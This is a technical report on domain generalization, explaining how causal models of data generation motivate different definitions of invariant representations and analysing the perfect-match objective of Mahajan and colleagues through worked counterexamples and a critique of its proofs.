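# Learning invariant representations when the causal features are unobserved: contrastive objectives and matching functions

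## The problem: the features that determine the label cannot be measured

Domain generalization is the study of machine learning models meant to work under conditions absent from their training data. A *domain* is a condition under which data is collected, such as a particular hospital, camera angle or road junction. The learner receives labelled examples from several domains but no data from the target domain, where it will be used. In domain adaptation, the learner also has unlabelled samples from the target. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) traces the field to a medical problem from 2011, automatically sorting cells in flow cytometry data.

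*Domain Generalization for Object Recognition with Multi-task Autoencoders* (Ghifary, Kleijn and colleagues, 2015) contains a simple test case. They took 1,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and rotated each by 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° and 75°. With the unrotated originals, this gives six domains, one for each angle, and every image has a counterpart in each of the other domains. The task is to identify digits at an angle absent from the training data. A person would recognize a digit by the shape of its strokes, which rotation doesn't change, but the data contain no measurement of shape. The learner has only pixel values, which change with the angle.

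### How ordinary training fails

The default method, empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools the examples from all training domains, ignores which domain each came from, and chooses the classifier f that minimizes the average loss, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i).

ERM classifies rotated digits well at angles between the training angles and less well at angles outside their range. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, trained on five angles and tested on the sixth. Accuracy was about 99% when the missing angle lay inside the range, 95.6% when it was 0° and 96.7% when it was 75°. Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2021), in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, made the test harder by using 2,000 training images per domain and reserving both extremes, 0° and 90°, for testing. ERM scored 93.0% with five training angles, 76.2% with three (30°, 45° and 60°) and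 59.7% with two (30° and 45°). The angle carried almost no information about the digit in these data. The network had presumably learnt to recognize shapes at the training angles and little else.

A worse failure occurs when a feature that varies with the domain does predict the label in training. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, created such a feature by colouring the digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so shape predicts the label 75% of the time at best. Colour agrees with the label in 80% of the images in one training domain and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images. ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test domain. When trained on greyscale copies, it reached 73.0% in the test domain.

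Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, distinguish diversity shifts, which introduce new values of an attribute such as rotation, from correlation shifts, which change how an attribute such as colour is correlated with the label. On their two-class digit task, ERM's accuracy was 61.9% under the rotation shift, 30.9% under the colour shift and 25.2% under both together, compared with 50% for guessing.

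Relying on colour is not a mistake by ERM's standard, as a small linear example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows. Let X_1 cause Y with noise of variance σ², and let Y cause X_2 with noise of variance 1. The least-squares prediction of Y then puts weight 1/(σ² + 1) on the cause, X_1, and σ²/(σ² + 1) on the effect, X_2. With σ² = 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other, the effect receives more than 90% of the weight in each. Using the effect cuts the squared error on the pooled data from 15 to just under 1, so a method that minimizes average training error has to use it. If X_2 is then set to a million in a new domain, the fitted rule makes very large errors, while predicting Y from X_1 alone works as well as before.

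Averaging also hides failures confined to some domains. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives an example with two rules. The first is wrong 30% of the time in every domain. The second is never wrong in half of the domains and wrong 50% of the time in the rest. ERM selects the second because its average error is lower, at 25%.

A classifier can fail under distribution shift even when shape alone predicts the label perfectly. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, built a digit task that a linear classifier can solve from shape without error, and added a binary "background" feature whose relation to the label reverses at test time. Test accuracy fell steadily as they strengthened that relation in training. They attribute the failure to two imbalances that the correlation creates in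 the data, one geometric and one statistical, and show that linear classifiers ignore the background in such easy tasks when neither imbalance is present. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) proves, for a simplified setting with two training domains, that ERM learns both the invariant and the spurious feature, and that the spurious one dominates when its signal is stronger. This would explain why refitting only the final classifier on unbiased data often repairs a network trained by ERM.

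Even so, ERM has been hard to beat. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that a carefully tuned version matched or outperformed the specialized methods of the time on average. As recently as September 2026, *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) reported no alternative training objective with a significant overall advantage. Nagarajan and colleagues take Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's result to mean that the alternatives may not yet be a substantial improvement on ERM. That seems fair, since knowing how a method fails does not necessarily tell us how to fix it.

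### A causal model of the data

Mahajan and colleagues model how the data arise in order to say what a better method should aim for. Their structural causal model is a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, with one equation for each variable. It centers on the *object* O, the thing that an input depicts. In the running example, an object is one handwritten digit on its sheet of paper, and the domain D is the camera angle. The *causal features* X_C are the shape of the strokes, the *domain-dependent features* X_A include the orientation, X is the grid of pixels, and Y is the label.

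- o := g_o(y_true, ε_o, ε_od). The true class (the digit that the writer intended) and chance produce an object, and because the noise term ε_od correlates with the domain, different domains may contain different objects.
- x_c := g_xc(o). The object alone fixes the causal features, without noise, so all photographs of one object share them exactly.
- x_a := g_xa(d, o, ε_xa). Domain and object together produce the domain-dependent features, with some randomness.
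- x := g_x(x_c, x_a, ε_x). Both groups of features combine to give the pixels.
- y := g_y(x_c, ε_y). The causal features determine the label, apart from noise that does not depend on the domain.

Mahajan and colleagues call the last function h, but this report calls it g_y to distinguish it from the classifier h that a learner fits. The learner always has x, y and d, and sometimes has information on which inputs share an object, but it never has x_c or x_a.

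In this model, changing the domain is an intervention that changes X_A but not X_C, as when the camera turns and the object stays fixed. Each photograph therefore has counterparts, mostly hypothetical, that show the same object in the other domains. These counterparts exist for the rotated digits but generally not for the chest X-rays, which come from three sources.

The model extends the one in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness* (Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen, 2017), which distinguishes "core" from "style" features and uses an identifier, such as the identity of the person in a photograph, to group images of the same object. *Conditional Variance Penalties* treats the domain as hidden and requires identifiers for a small fraction of the images. Mahajan and colleagues assume the domain is observed, and they allow objects of the same class to differ between domains.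 For example, if the clerks at the office that photographs at 30° cross their sevens, the shapes of sevens vary with the angle even though the cameras don't alter them. This dependence is a large part of why the older methods fail.

### Two independence facts

Two variables A and B are conditionally independent given C, written A ⊥ B | C, if someone who already knows C learns nothing about B from A. In a causal graph, we can find such independences using d-separation. This rule says that A and B are independent given what we know if every path between them is blocked, where a path can follow arrows in either direction. Knowing C blocks a chain (A → C → B) or a fork (A ← C → B). A collider (A → C ← B) blocks the path unless we know C or something that C causes. The image is a collider because the digit's shape and the camera's orientation both affect it. Knowing only the camera angle may not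 help someone tell whether the digit is a 6 or a 9, but someone who sees a picture of a "6" and learns that the camera was upside down can conclude that the digit is a 9.

First, the label is independent of the domain given the causal features (Y ⊥ D | X_C). The only arrow into Y comes from X_C, and no arrow leaves Y, so every path from D to Y ends with X_C → Y. X_C is therefore not a collider on any of these paths, and conditioning on it blocks them all.

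The second is X_C ⊥ D | O, which means that given the object, the causal features do not depend on the domain. The only arrow into X_C comes from O, so conditioning on O blocks every path through that arrow. The other paths go through the image, as in D → X_A → X ← X_C, and the collider X blocks them. This independence also follows from the second equation, since X_C is a fixed function of the object. It is the basis for penalizing differences between the representations of matched inputs.

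Without O, the second fact fails. X_C can depend on D through the correlation between objects and domains, and knowing the class does not remove this dependence. Rival definitions of invariance differ on this point.

### In what sense the features are causal

Whether features of an image cause its label depends on where the label came from. A radiologist's reading of an X-ray is an effect of the image, but the result of a biopsy on the same patient is not. Arjovsky and colleagues present two views of the causal direction as a conversation between two students. One reports Bernhard Schölkopf's position that the pixels of a handwritten digit are an effect of the concept in the writer's mind. The other replies that the labels in most datasets are annotations, which people produced by looking at the pixels. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen use a model in which the class causes the image, but they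 accept in a footnote that the direction reverses when a human classifies an existing picture.

*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) points out that, under the annotation view, P(Y | X) is stable across domains if annotators everywhere apply one rule to the pixels, so ERM should already work well. The two digit experiments differ from this case in different ways. In the coloured digits, the label determines the colour, so the label is not simply an annotation of the finished picture. In the rotated digits, the rule is stable, but the test images lie outside the range of the training images, where the learner has no data from which to learn the rule.

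Mahajan and colleagues accommodate both views by putting two labels in the graph. The true class y_true causes the object, and an annotator assigns the recorded label y in response to X_C. "Causal" then means only that changing the strokes, but not the camera angle, would have changed the annotator's label. Even this holds only over a certain range of domains, since rotating a 6 by 180° changes what people call it. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen similarly question whether grey is a core or a style feature of an elephant.

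Mahajan and colleagues state that their independence results hold whichever label one uses. This is clear for the second fact, which doesn't involve a label. But if Y is the true class, the graph alone does not guarantee the first fact. The true class and the domain both affect the object, so conditioning on X_C, an effect of the object, can make them dependent. Suppose one office writes its 1 with a long upstroke and another writes its 7 without a bar, so that the two shapes coincide. Whether that shape means 1 or 7 then depends on the office. The first fact still holds if shape determines the true class, which it nearly always does for digits but may well not for tumours.

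### What it would mean to recover X_C

If X_C were observed, the learner could simply estimate the conditional expectation E[Y | X_C]. This is the best predictor from X_C under squared error or cross-entropy, and by the first fact it is the same in every domain. Because X_C is hidden, the learner instead has to train a *representation* Φ, which maps an input to a feature vector, and a classifier h, which acts on that vector. The goal is for h(Φ(x)) to approximate E[Y | X_C].

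This goal assumes that X_C can be determined from the input. If a photograph is so blurred that it could show a 1 or a 7, it helps to know how common each digit is in the photograph's domain, so no single rule will be best in every domain.

"Recovering" X_C can mean several things, some stricter than others. The weakest requirement is that h(Φ(x)) predict well in new domains, which is possible even if Φ retains the camera angle, as long as h ignores it. A stricter requirement is that Φ(x) depend only on X_C, so that turning the camera doesn't change it, but a constant Φ also meets this requirement. Block-identifiability is stricter still and requires Φ(x) to be an invertible function of X_C, so that it contains all of X_C and nothing else. The strictest requirement is to recover each hidden variable separately, such as slant and stroke width. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation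 Learning* (2026) writes this as Z_j = ψ_j(Z′_π(j)), where Z′ denotes the true variables. Each learned coordinate Z_j then equals one true variable, up to a reordering π and an invertible rescaling ψ_j.

The general term for such claims is *identifiability*. A hidden quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the data, together with stated assumptions, determines it up to a stated ambiguity. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Moran and Aragam (2025) collect the permitted ambiguities in an "indeterminacy set", which always contains the identity and may also contain, for example, all reorderings of the variables. Assuming that the hidden variables are independent of one another is not enough, because infinitely many tangled alternatives can still reproduce the observed data exactly. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with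 Guarantees* (2025) cites this result from earlier work. The classical solution is to assume also that the hidden variables mix linearly and are not Gaussian.

In the model of Mahajan and colleagues, X_C is not identifiable, even if the learner knows every object and has data from interventions on the domain. They prove this with a counterexample in which y = o and x = o + o·d. Here x_c can be o or any other invertible function of o, such as o³, as long as the later equations apply the inverse, which for o³ is a cube root. Every choice gives the same y and x (for example, y = 2 and x = 8 when o = 2 and d = 3), so a learner could not tell from any data which one is correct.

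The counterexample shows that X_C cannot be identified exactly, but it doesn't rule out recovering X_C up to an invertible function. The alternative versions of X_C are all invertible functions of one another, so a classifier could work equally well from any of them. The model doesn't guarantee this weaker kind of recovery, however. Mahajan and colleagues warn in their conference slides that solving their objective may not return the true causal features, and Kaur and colleagues describe the independence conditions that X_C satisfies as necessary but not sufficient for a predictor whose risk stays the same across domains. A learner can impose such a condition on Φ to rule out representations that violate it, but how good the remaining ones are depends on which condition it imposes.

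## Four conditions that have been called invariance

Researchers have used the word invariance for at least four independence conditions. Each relates the domain D to the representation, where Φ is short for Φ(X):

- Φ ⊥ D, or marginal invariance. The representation has the same distribution in every domain.
- Φ ⊥ D | Y, or class-conditional invariance. Within each class, the representation has the same distribution in every domain.
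- Y ⊥ D | Φ, the idea behind invariant risk minimization (IRM). Inputs with the same representation have the same probability of each label, whichever domain they come from.
- Φ ⊥ D | O, or object invariance. Among inputs that depict one object, the representation has the same distribution in every domain.

In the causal model of Mahajan and colleagues, X_C satisfies the IRM condition and object invariance because of the two independence facts derived earlier. It generally violates marginal and class-conditional invariance, which many earlier methods rely on.

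### Matching the distribution of the features

*A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the main ways of enforcing marginal invariance. A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) places a label classifier and a domain classifier on top of Φ, and trains Φ so that the label can be predicted and the domain cannot. CORAL (correlation alignment) matches the second-order statistics of the features across domains. Other methods minimize the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions. The class-conditional version of DANN has one domain classifier per class, plus one for all classes together, weighted equally.

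X_C violates marginal invariance because of the path from D through the object to X_C. If the office that photographs at 30° receives mostly ones and the office at 45° mostly eights, the distribution of stroke shapes will differ between the two angles. Mahajan and colleagues show that removing this correlation between label and domain, which earlier critics had blamed, is not enough, because the objects within each class must also be independent of the domain. For example, two offices can receive the same number of sevens but different numbers of crossed sevens.

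Class-conditional invariance allows for different class proportions but not for the crossed sevens. Conditioning on the class leaves the path from D through O to X_C open, because neither the true class nor the recorded label lies on that path.

The linear example from Arjovsky and colleagues has the same problem, even though it has no classes. The variance of the cause X_1 differs between the training domains, so a method that requires equal feature distributions cannot use X_1 unchanged.

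### Keeping the best classifier the same

Arjovsky and colleagues put the requirement on the classifier instead. They say Φ "elicits an invariant predictor" if a single classifier on top of Φ minimizes the loss in every domain. Under squared error or cross-entropy, this amounts to E[Y | Φ = h] being equal across domains for every value h that occurs in all of them.

In the linear example, a regression on the cause alone has a coefficient of 1 in both training domains. A regression on the effect alone has a coefficient of 0.952 in one domain and 0.976 in the other, and the weights in a regression on both cause and effect also differ between domains. Only the first regression is stable, so IRM selects the cause.

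Equal expectations of Y given Φ are a slightly weaker requirement than Y ⊥ D | Φ. In this example, the noise in Y also has a different variance in each domain, so Y varies more around the same prediction in one domain than in the other. With two classes, the requirements are equivalent because the expectation determines the whole distribution of the label. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) adds that the loss can differ between domains even when the full conditional distribution of Y given Φ is the same. This can happen when values of Φ for which the label is hard to predict are more common in one domain.

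X_C satisfies the IRM condition, but many other representations may too. How many the condition rules out depends on whether the label affects the domain-dependent features. In the coloured digits it does, because colour is an effect of both the label and the domain. *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization* (2021) uses such a graph. The domain-dependent feature is a collider, so conditioning on it makes Y depend on D again. If the two labels are equally common, an image whose shape indicates label 1 and whose colour indicates label 0 has a 43% probability of being labelled 1 in the first training domain, 25% in the second and 96% in the test domain. A representation that keeps both shape and colour therefore fails the IRM condition, while one that keeps only shape satisfies it.

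In the graph of Mahajan and colleagues, however, no arrow leaves Y. Given X_C, the label does not depend on X_A, so a representation that keeps the camera angle along with the shape also satisfies Y ⊥ D | Φ. In fact, any Φ that determines the domain satisfies this condition trivially, because D adds no information once Φ(x) is known.

The condition can also exclude representations that depend only on X_C. Suppose Φ records only whether a digit contains a closed loop. The probability that a looped digit is an 8 depends on how common 8s are in the domain relative to 0s, 6s and 9s, so the best classifier changes from domain to domain. Zhang and colleagues prove that every representation based only on the causal features satisfies the condition, but they assume that X_C has the same distribution in every domain and that the hidden features determine the input exactly.

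A constant Φ always satisfies marginal, class-conditional and object invariance. *Invariant Information Bottleneck* warns that a constant Φ also satisfies the IRM condition, and requires Φ to be informative about the label. Strictly, this is true only if the class proportions are equal across domains, because Y ⊥ D | Φ reduces to Y ⊥ D when Φ is constant.

Enforcing the IRM condition exactly is difficult, since every candidate Φ requires a separate search for the best classifier in each domain. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a penalty, in a version called IRMv1:

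min over Φ of Σ_d [ R_d(Φ) + λ ‖∇_{w | w=1} R_d(w·Φ)‖² ].

Here Φ outputs the prediction itself, R_d is the average loss in domain d, and w is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. The gradient shows whether scaling all the predictions up or down slightly would reduce the loss in that domain. If it would, the classifier is not optimal there and the penalty is positive. The derivation covers only linear classifiers on top of Φ, which Mahajan and colleagues consider a limitation of the method.

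A more serious problem arises when a network fits its training data perfectly. If h(Φ(x)) equals the label for every training example, Φ determines the label in the same way in every training domain, so the IRM condition holds on those data whatever features Φ uses. Mahajan and colleagues observed this on rotated digits and rotated Fashion-MNIST clothing images. As the training error of plain ERM went to zero, so did the IRM penalty, although the objective did not include that penalty. The distance between the representations of matched inputs did not go to zero, since two images can both receive the right label and still have quite different feature vectors.

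### Holding the object fixed

Object invariance is the only one of the four conditions that X_C and every function of X_C satisfy in this model without further assumptions. Even the closed-loop feature satisfies it, but orientation does not, because the arrow from D to X_A remains when the object is known. A method based on this condition penalizes the distance between representations of inputs that share an object, and the classification loss keeps Φ from collapsing to a constant.

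In *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, Wang and Veitch (2022) give a closely related definition without an object variable. They write X(z) for the input that would have arisen if the spurious factors had taken the value z, and call a feature g counterfactually invariant if g(X(z)) = g(X(z′)) for all z and z′. Their example is a system that screened retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease at 11 clinics in Thailand, where room lighting, camera condition and the use of eye drops varied. Lighting doesn't affect whether a blood vessel is damaged, so a feature that records the damage is invariant in their sense, while one that records brightness isn't.

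The drawback is that this condition requires knowing which inputs share an object, and some objects have to appear in at least two domains. If every patient has an X-ray at one hospital only, any representation satisfies the condition on the observed data. Marginal invariance, class-conditional invariance and the IRM condition need only the inputs, labels and domains. Zhang and colleagues say that what such methods enforce is necessary but not sufficient for a predictor to ignore the domain-dependent features, and that pairs are stronger information than domain labels. They also note that several domains are generally thought easier to collect than many pairs.

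### Why the conditions conflict

A feature can satisfy class-conditional invariance and violate two of the other conditions. Suppose a shadow appears on the X-rays of 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without it. Because these rates are the same at every hospital, the shadow is class-conditionally invariant. At hospital A half the patients have pneumonia, and at hospital B only 10% do. The shadow therefore appears in 45% of the images at A and 17% at B, so it is not marginally invariant. A patient with the shadow has pneumonia with probability 89% at A and 47% at B, so it also violates the IRM condition.

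Imposing several conditions together does not resolve the conflict. Marginal invariance and the IRM condition together require the pair (Φ, Y) to have the same distribution in every hospital, which is impossible if disease rates differ between them. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* makes this point about joint invariance and concludes that the right notion of invariance depends on what we know about the set of domains.

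Wang and Veitch work out that dependence for one class of problems. They assume that an unobserved common cause links the label to spurious factors, such as lighting, and that domains differ only in how this common cause is distributed. They prove that only three families of causal graph fit this description. In each family, a different quantity stays constant across domains. The stable part of the input is the part that the spurious factors do not affect.

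| Causal structure | Example | What is constant across domains |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal: the label causes the input | Eye disease and a photograph of the retina | The stable part, given the label |
| Confounded descendant: the stable part causes the label, and the label may affect the rest of the input | Disease predicted from many medical tests | The label, given the stable part |
| Confounded outcome: the common cause links the label to the spurious factors but not to the stable part | Whether a reader finds a product review helpful, when cheerful people write more reviews of some products | The stable part, unconditionally |

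Class-conditional matching is therefore appropriate for anti-causal problems if each class has the same distribution in every domain. This condition may not hold when domain and object are correlated, which Mahajan and colleagues allow. For example, one hospital may see more advanced cases of pneumonia than another. Even when the condition holds, matching does not always lead to a good predictor. Zhang and colleagues point out that P(Y | X_C) may still change across domains in the anti-causal case, as it does for the shadow, and then no single classifier can be optimal in every domain.

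### A counterexample in two dimensions

Mahajan and colleagues show with a small example how class-conditional matching can select the wrong feature. The learner observes two numbers, x1 = x_c + α_d and x2 = α_d. The label is 1 if x_c ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. The offset α_d depends only on the domain and equals 1 in the first training domain, 2 in the second and 0 in the test domain. The causal feature x_c is easy to compute as x1 − x2.

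The distribution of x_c within each class also changes between the training domains. All the distributions are uniform on the following intervals:

| Class | x_c in domain 1 | x_c in domain 2 | x1 in domain 1 | x1 in domain 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = 1 | (1, 3) | (0, 2) | (2, 4) | (2, 4) |
| Y = 0 | (−2, 0) | (−3, −1) | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |

From domain 1 to domain 2, x_c decreases by 1 and the offset increases by 1, so they cancel in x1. As a result, x1 satisfies class-conditional invariance exactly, while x_c violates it. The same holds for marginal invariance if the class proportions are the same in both domains.

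The rule "predict 1 if x1 exceeds 1.5" classifies every training example correctly. In the test domain the offset is 0, so x1 equals x_c and the correct threshold is 0. Suppose the classes are equally common there, with x_c uniform on (0, 2) for the positive class and on (−2, 0) for the negative class. The rule classifies all of the negative examples correctly but only the quarter of the positive ones with x_c above 1.5, so its accuracy is 62.5%. Other thresholds between 1 and 2 fit the training data equally well and have test accuracies between 50% and 75%. These values of x_c all occur in training, so the failure is not due to unfamiliar causal features.

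x1 also satisfies the IRM condition because it gives zero training error in both domains. In both, every training example with x1 in (2, 4) has label 1, and every one with x1 in (−1, 1) has label 0. This relation fails only in the test domain, where an example with x1 = 0.5 has label 1.

The conditions allow different values of b in representations of the form x1 + b·x2, which equals x_c + (1 + b)α_d. Class-conditional invariance holds only for b = 0, which gives the wrong feature, x1. The IRM condition holds for every b from −1 to 1, because each of these combinations separates the classes perfectly with a single threshold. This range includes the correct value, b = −1, but the training data give no reason to prefer it. Object invariance holds only for b = −1. For example, an object with x_c = 1.5 has x1 = 2.5 in the first domain and 3.5 in the second, while x1 − x2 is 1.5 in both. Pairing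 random members of the same class instead does not work here, because such pairs are also closer together in x1 than in x_c.

### When class-conditional matching is enough

The counterexample depends on P(X_C | Y) changing between domains. In Proposition 1, Mahajan and colleagues consider the case where it stays constant. They conclude that if X_C determines the label without noise, the domain-dependent features vary across domains, and X_C ⊥ D | Y, then a representation trained for class-conditional invariance will be independent of the domain given X_C.

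The proof uses conditional entropy. H(D | Y) measures how uncertain the domain remains once the class is known.

1. Training for class-conditional invariance amounts to choosing Φ to make H(D | Y, Φ) as large as possible. Extra information cannot increase entropy, so the maximum is H(D | Y), and the best Φ reaches it.
2. By the third premise, X_C adds no information about the domain once the class is known, so H(D | Y) = H(D | Y, X_C).
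3. The representation does not cause X_C, so X_C cannot be a collider between D and Φ. Conditioning on it should therefore leave D and Φ independent, which gives H(D | Y, X_C) = H(D | Y, X_C, Φ).
4. Since X_C determines Y, we can drop Y from both sides. This leaves H(D | X_C) = H(D | X_C, Φ), which is the conclusion.

The third step requires an additional assumption. Suppose that, at both 30° and 45°, half of the digits in each class have thick strokes. Let Φ contain the class and one extra bit, which is 1 for thick digits at 30° and thin digits at 45°, and 0 otherwise. The bit equals 1 for half of each class at either angle, so Φ is class-conditionally invariant. But the bit and the stroke thickness together determine the angle, which contradicts the conclusion.

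One could rule out such cases by assuming that every independence in the data comes from a blocked path in the graph rather than from effects that happen to cancel. This assumption is common for natural data but less safe for a learned representation, because a training objective that rewards independence scores a cancellation as highly as a true absence of influence.

Proposition 3 covers the case in which objects correlate with the domain. It assumes the causal graph and this correlation, but nothing further about the classes. The path from D through O to X_C is then open, both unconditionally and given the class, so X_C satisfies neither marginal nor class-conditional invariance. More data from the same domains will not change this. In terms of entropy, H(D | Y, X_C) is smaller than H(D | Y), so the training objective scores X_C below representations that reveal less about the domain.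 Here too, an open path only permits dependence, so the argument also assumes that no cancellation hides it.

The proposition concerns X_C itself, and its consequences for prediction are milder than they may seem. The proof ends by claiming that no function of X_C is optimal under these conditions either, which is too strong, because a constant function of X_C satisfies both. When X_C determines the label without noise, the label is also a function of X_C, and it satisfies class-conditional invariance because it cannot depend on the domain once its value is fixed. In the two-dimensional example, a Φ that outputs 1 when x1 ≥ x2 and 0 otherwise is class-conditionally invariant and classifies every domain perfectly. Class-conditional invariance permits this solution but gives a learner no reason to prefer it to x1.

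### The slab experiment

Mahajan and colleagues also compared the methods on artificial data in which P(X_C | Y) is constant, the condition most favorable to class-conditional matching. Each point has two features. The causal feature x2 falls into one of seven slabs, intervals that alternate between the two classes, so a classifier has to learn several thresholds. The spurious feature x1 has a simple linear relation to the label, with noise of 0 and 0.1 in the two training domains and 1.0 in the target domain. Each domain has 1,000 points, and the design includes flipping 10% of the labels. Two points from different domains are a perfect match if they lie in the same slab.

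| Method | Target accuracy, mean of ten seeds |
|---|---|
| ERM | 57.6% |
| DANN, CORAL, MMD and the class-conditional version of each | 53.0% to 64.7% |
| Random matches within a class | 59.5% |
| Perfect matches | 77.8% |

Some of the six distribution-matching methods did worse than ERM, and the best improved on it by about seven percentage points. Training with perfect matches improved on it by about twenty, but more than a fifth of the target points were still misclassified. Perfect matches have an advantage in this comparison because knowing which points share a slab is close to knowing the causal feature.

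Proposition 3 cannot explain the poor results of the class-conditional methods, because here x2 does satisfy their condition. But x1 almost satisfies it too. Its distribution within each class differs between the training domains only because of the small difference in noise, and Mahajan and colleagues note that a slight shift in the distribution of x1 is enough to meet the condition. (Because some labels are flipped, the data also do not strictly meet the no-noise premise of Proposition 1.) Since both features satisfy the condition, or nearly do, the classification loss and the optimizer determine which one is learned.

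Mahajan and colleagues conjecture that these accuracies result from simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to rely on the simplest predictive feature even when a more complicated one would be more reliable. Here the simplest feature is a single threshold on x1. The accuracies fit that explanation but don't establish it, since a penalty that was merely hard to optimize could have produced similar numbers. Whatever the cause of the preference for x1, perfect matches discourage it. Two points in the same slab can have quite different values of x1, and the objective then penalizes a representation built on x1 for the distance between them.

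## Matching inputs known to share their causes

Sometimes we know which inputs share an object. A digit rotated by computer has the same strokes as the original, and a clinic that photographs each patient under two lamps can record which pictures show the same patient. Mahajan and colleagues give a training objective for this case, taking the idea of an object from Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's conditional variance penalty.

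### The perfect-match objective

The *matching function* Ω takes two inputs from different domains and equals 1 if they come from the same object and 0 otherwise. If 2,000 digits each appear at five angles, every digit gives ten pairs, so Ω equals 1 for 20,000 pairs. Mahajan and colleagues first state the goal as a constrained problem, which is to minimize the prediction loss while keeping the distance between the representations of matched inputs at exactly zero. For training, they turn the constraint into a penalty with weight λ:

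min over h, Φ of Σ_d L_d(h(Φ(X)), Y) + λ Σ_{Ω(j,k)=1} dist(Φ(x_j), Φ(x_k)).

Here L_d is the prediction loss summed over domain d, and the second sum runs over all matched pairs. In their experiments, L_d is the cross-entropy, dist is the ℓ2 (Euclidean) distance, Φ is the last layer of the network, and h is the identity. *GRIT* (Bai, Currie and colleagues, 2025), a study of learning from known pairs, points out that the penalty then acts on the logits, the class scores that the network converts into probabilities. To avoid the penalty, two photographs of one digit must receive the same ten scores, but their features in earlier layers may still differ.

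A constant Φ makes every distance zero, so the network could minimize the second term alone without learning anything. The prediction loss penalizes a constant Φ. With ten equally common classes, a network that gives every image the same scores has an average cross-entropy of at least ln 10, or about 2.30, per image, whereas a good classifier comes close to 0. Mahajan and colleagues motivate this term by noting that X_C depends on the object, so a representation should be informative about the object too. The loss only encourages Φ to be informative about the label, which is a weaker requirement.

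This safeguard can fail if λ is too large. Suppose the best classifier a network can reach has almost no prediction loss but leaves matched inputs slightly apart, with a total distance of 0.5 per image. A constant function has a lower objective than this classifier once λ exceeds about 4.6.

### What the learner can still recover

The learner cannot identify X_C even when every match is known, as the earlier counterexample with y = o and x = o + o·d showed. Mahajan and colleagues state this as their Proposition 2. The learner can infer from the data how the object affects the label and the image, but not how much of that effect comes from g_xc and how much comes from the later equations. Interventions on the domain don't help, because in the example they only change the factor d in the term o·d.

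The learner can still look for a function of X_C that predicts well. Such a function need not retain all of X_C. For digits, the ten class probabilities are enough, so the function can discard stroke thickness. Stronger theorems for paired views show that a learner can recover everything the views share, up to an invertible function, but they require further assumptions about the hidden variables.

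The counterexample also shows that perfect matching can fail when the input does not determine the object. Object 2 gives x = 4 in domain 1 and x = 8 in domain 3. Object 4 gives x = 8 in domain 1 and x = 16 in domain 3. The constraint therefore requires Φ(4) = Φ(8) = Φ(16), so the two objects receive the same representation even though their labels are 2 and 4. Every match is correct, but an input of 8 could come from either object. The guarantee below requires X_C to be computable from the input, which the causal model alone does not ensure.

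### Theorem 1 and its proof

In Theorem 1, Mahajan and colleagues state that, with a finite number of domains and unlimited data in each, Φ(x) = x_c satisfies the matching constraint. They also state that the ideal classifier f* = E[Y | X_C] minimizes the penalized objective for some value of λ, under two conditions. First, the loss must be one that the conditional expectation minimizes, such as squared error or cross-entropy. Second, the effect of the domain must be random, which they write as P(X_a | O, D) < 1 for every feature X_a that the domain directly causes. A hand-held camera tilted at roughly 30° meets this second condition, but a program that rotates every digit by exactly 30° does not.

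The proof has five steps.

1. The object alone determines x_c, so matched inputs have the same x_c and the distance between them is zero. Distances cannot be negative, so no representation does better on the penalty.
2. Suppose some other representation satisfies the constraint but depends on a domain-dependent feature X_a. Take two inputs of one object from different domains. Since the domain's effect is random, their values of X_a differ with positive probability. Their representations then differ too, which violates the constraint. So every representation that satisfies the constraint is a function of X_C, possibly a constant one.
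3. The classifier h(Φ(x)) is therefore a function of X_C. The best such function in domain d is E[Y | X_C, D = d], which equals E[Y | X_C] because the label is independent of the domain given X_C.
4. The pooled loss is a weighted average of the losses in the separate domains. E[Y | X_C] minimizes each of them, so it minimizes the average whatever the weights are. It also minimizes the loss over all domains, including unseen ones, so it equals f*.
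5. By a Lagrange multiplier argument, the penalized objective is equivalent to the constrained one for some λ.

If X_C can be computed from the input, the first, third and fourth steps follow from the causal model, at least for values of X_C that occur in training. The second and fifth steps are harder to defend.

### Does a change in X_A always change Φ?

The second step assumes that if Φ depends on X_a at all, then two inputs with different values of X_a have different representations. This holds if Φ encodes the exact camera angle, but not if it encodes only whether the angle exceeds 80°. If the training cameras stay near 30° and 45°, that bit is 0 in every training image, so it is the same for both images in every matched pair. At 90° the bit becomes 1, a value that never occurred when the classifier h was trained.

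The step also fails when Φ corrects for X_a. Mahajan and colleagues give an example in a comment on the theorem. With two training domains, one at 0° and one at α°, a network can memorize how to rotate the second domain's digits back by α°. Matched digits then have identical representations, but the network fails at other angles. They present this as an exception, since the theorem does not apply to domains with a deterministic effect, such as those in Rotated MNIST.

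However, lack of randomness does not seem to be the real problem. The two angles differ in every matched pair of this example, so by the logic of the second step the representations should differ too. But they are identical, because the network has corrected for the difference in angle. It can do the same when the angles are random, provided it learns to correct every angle that occurs in training.

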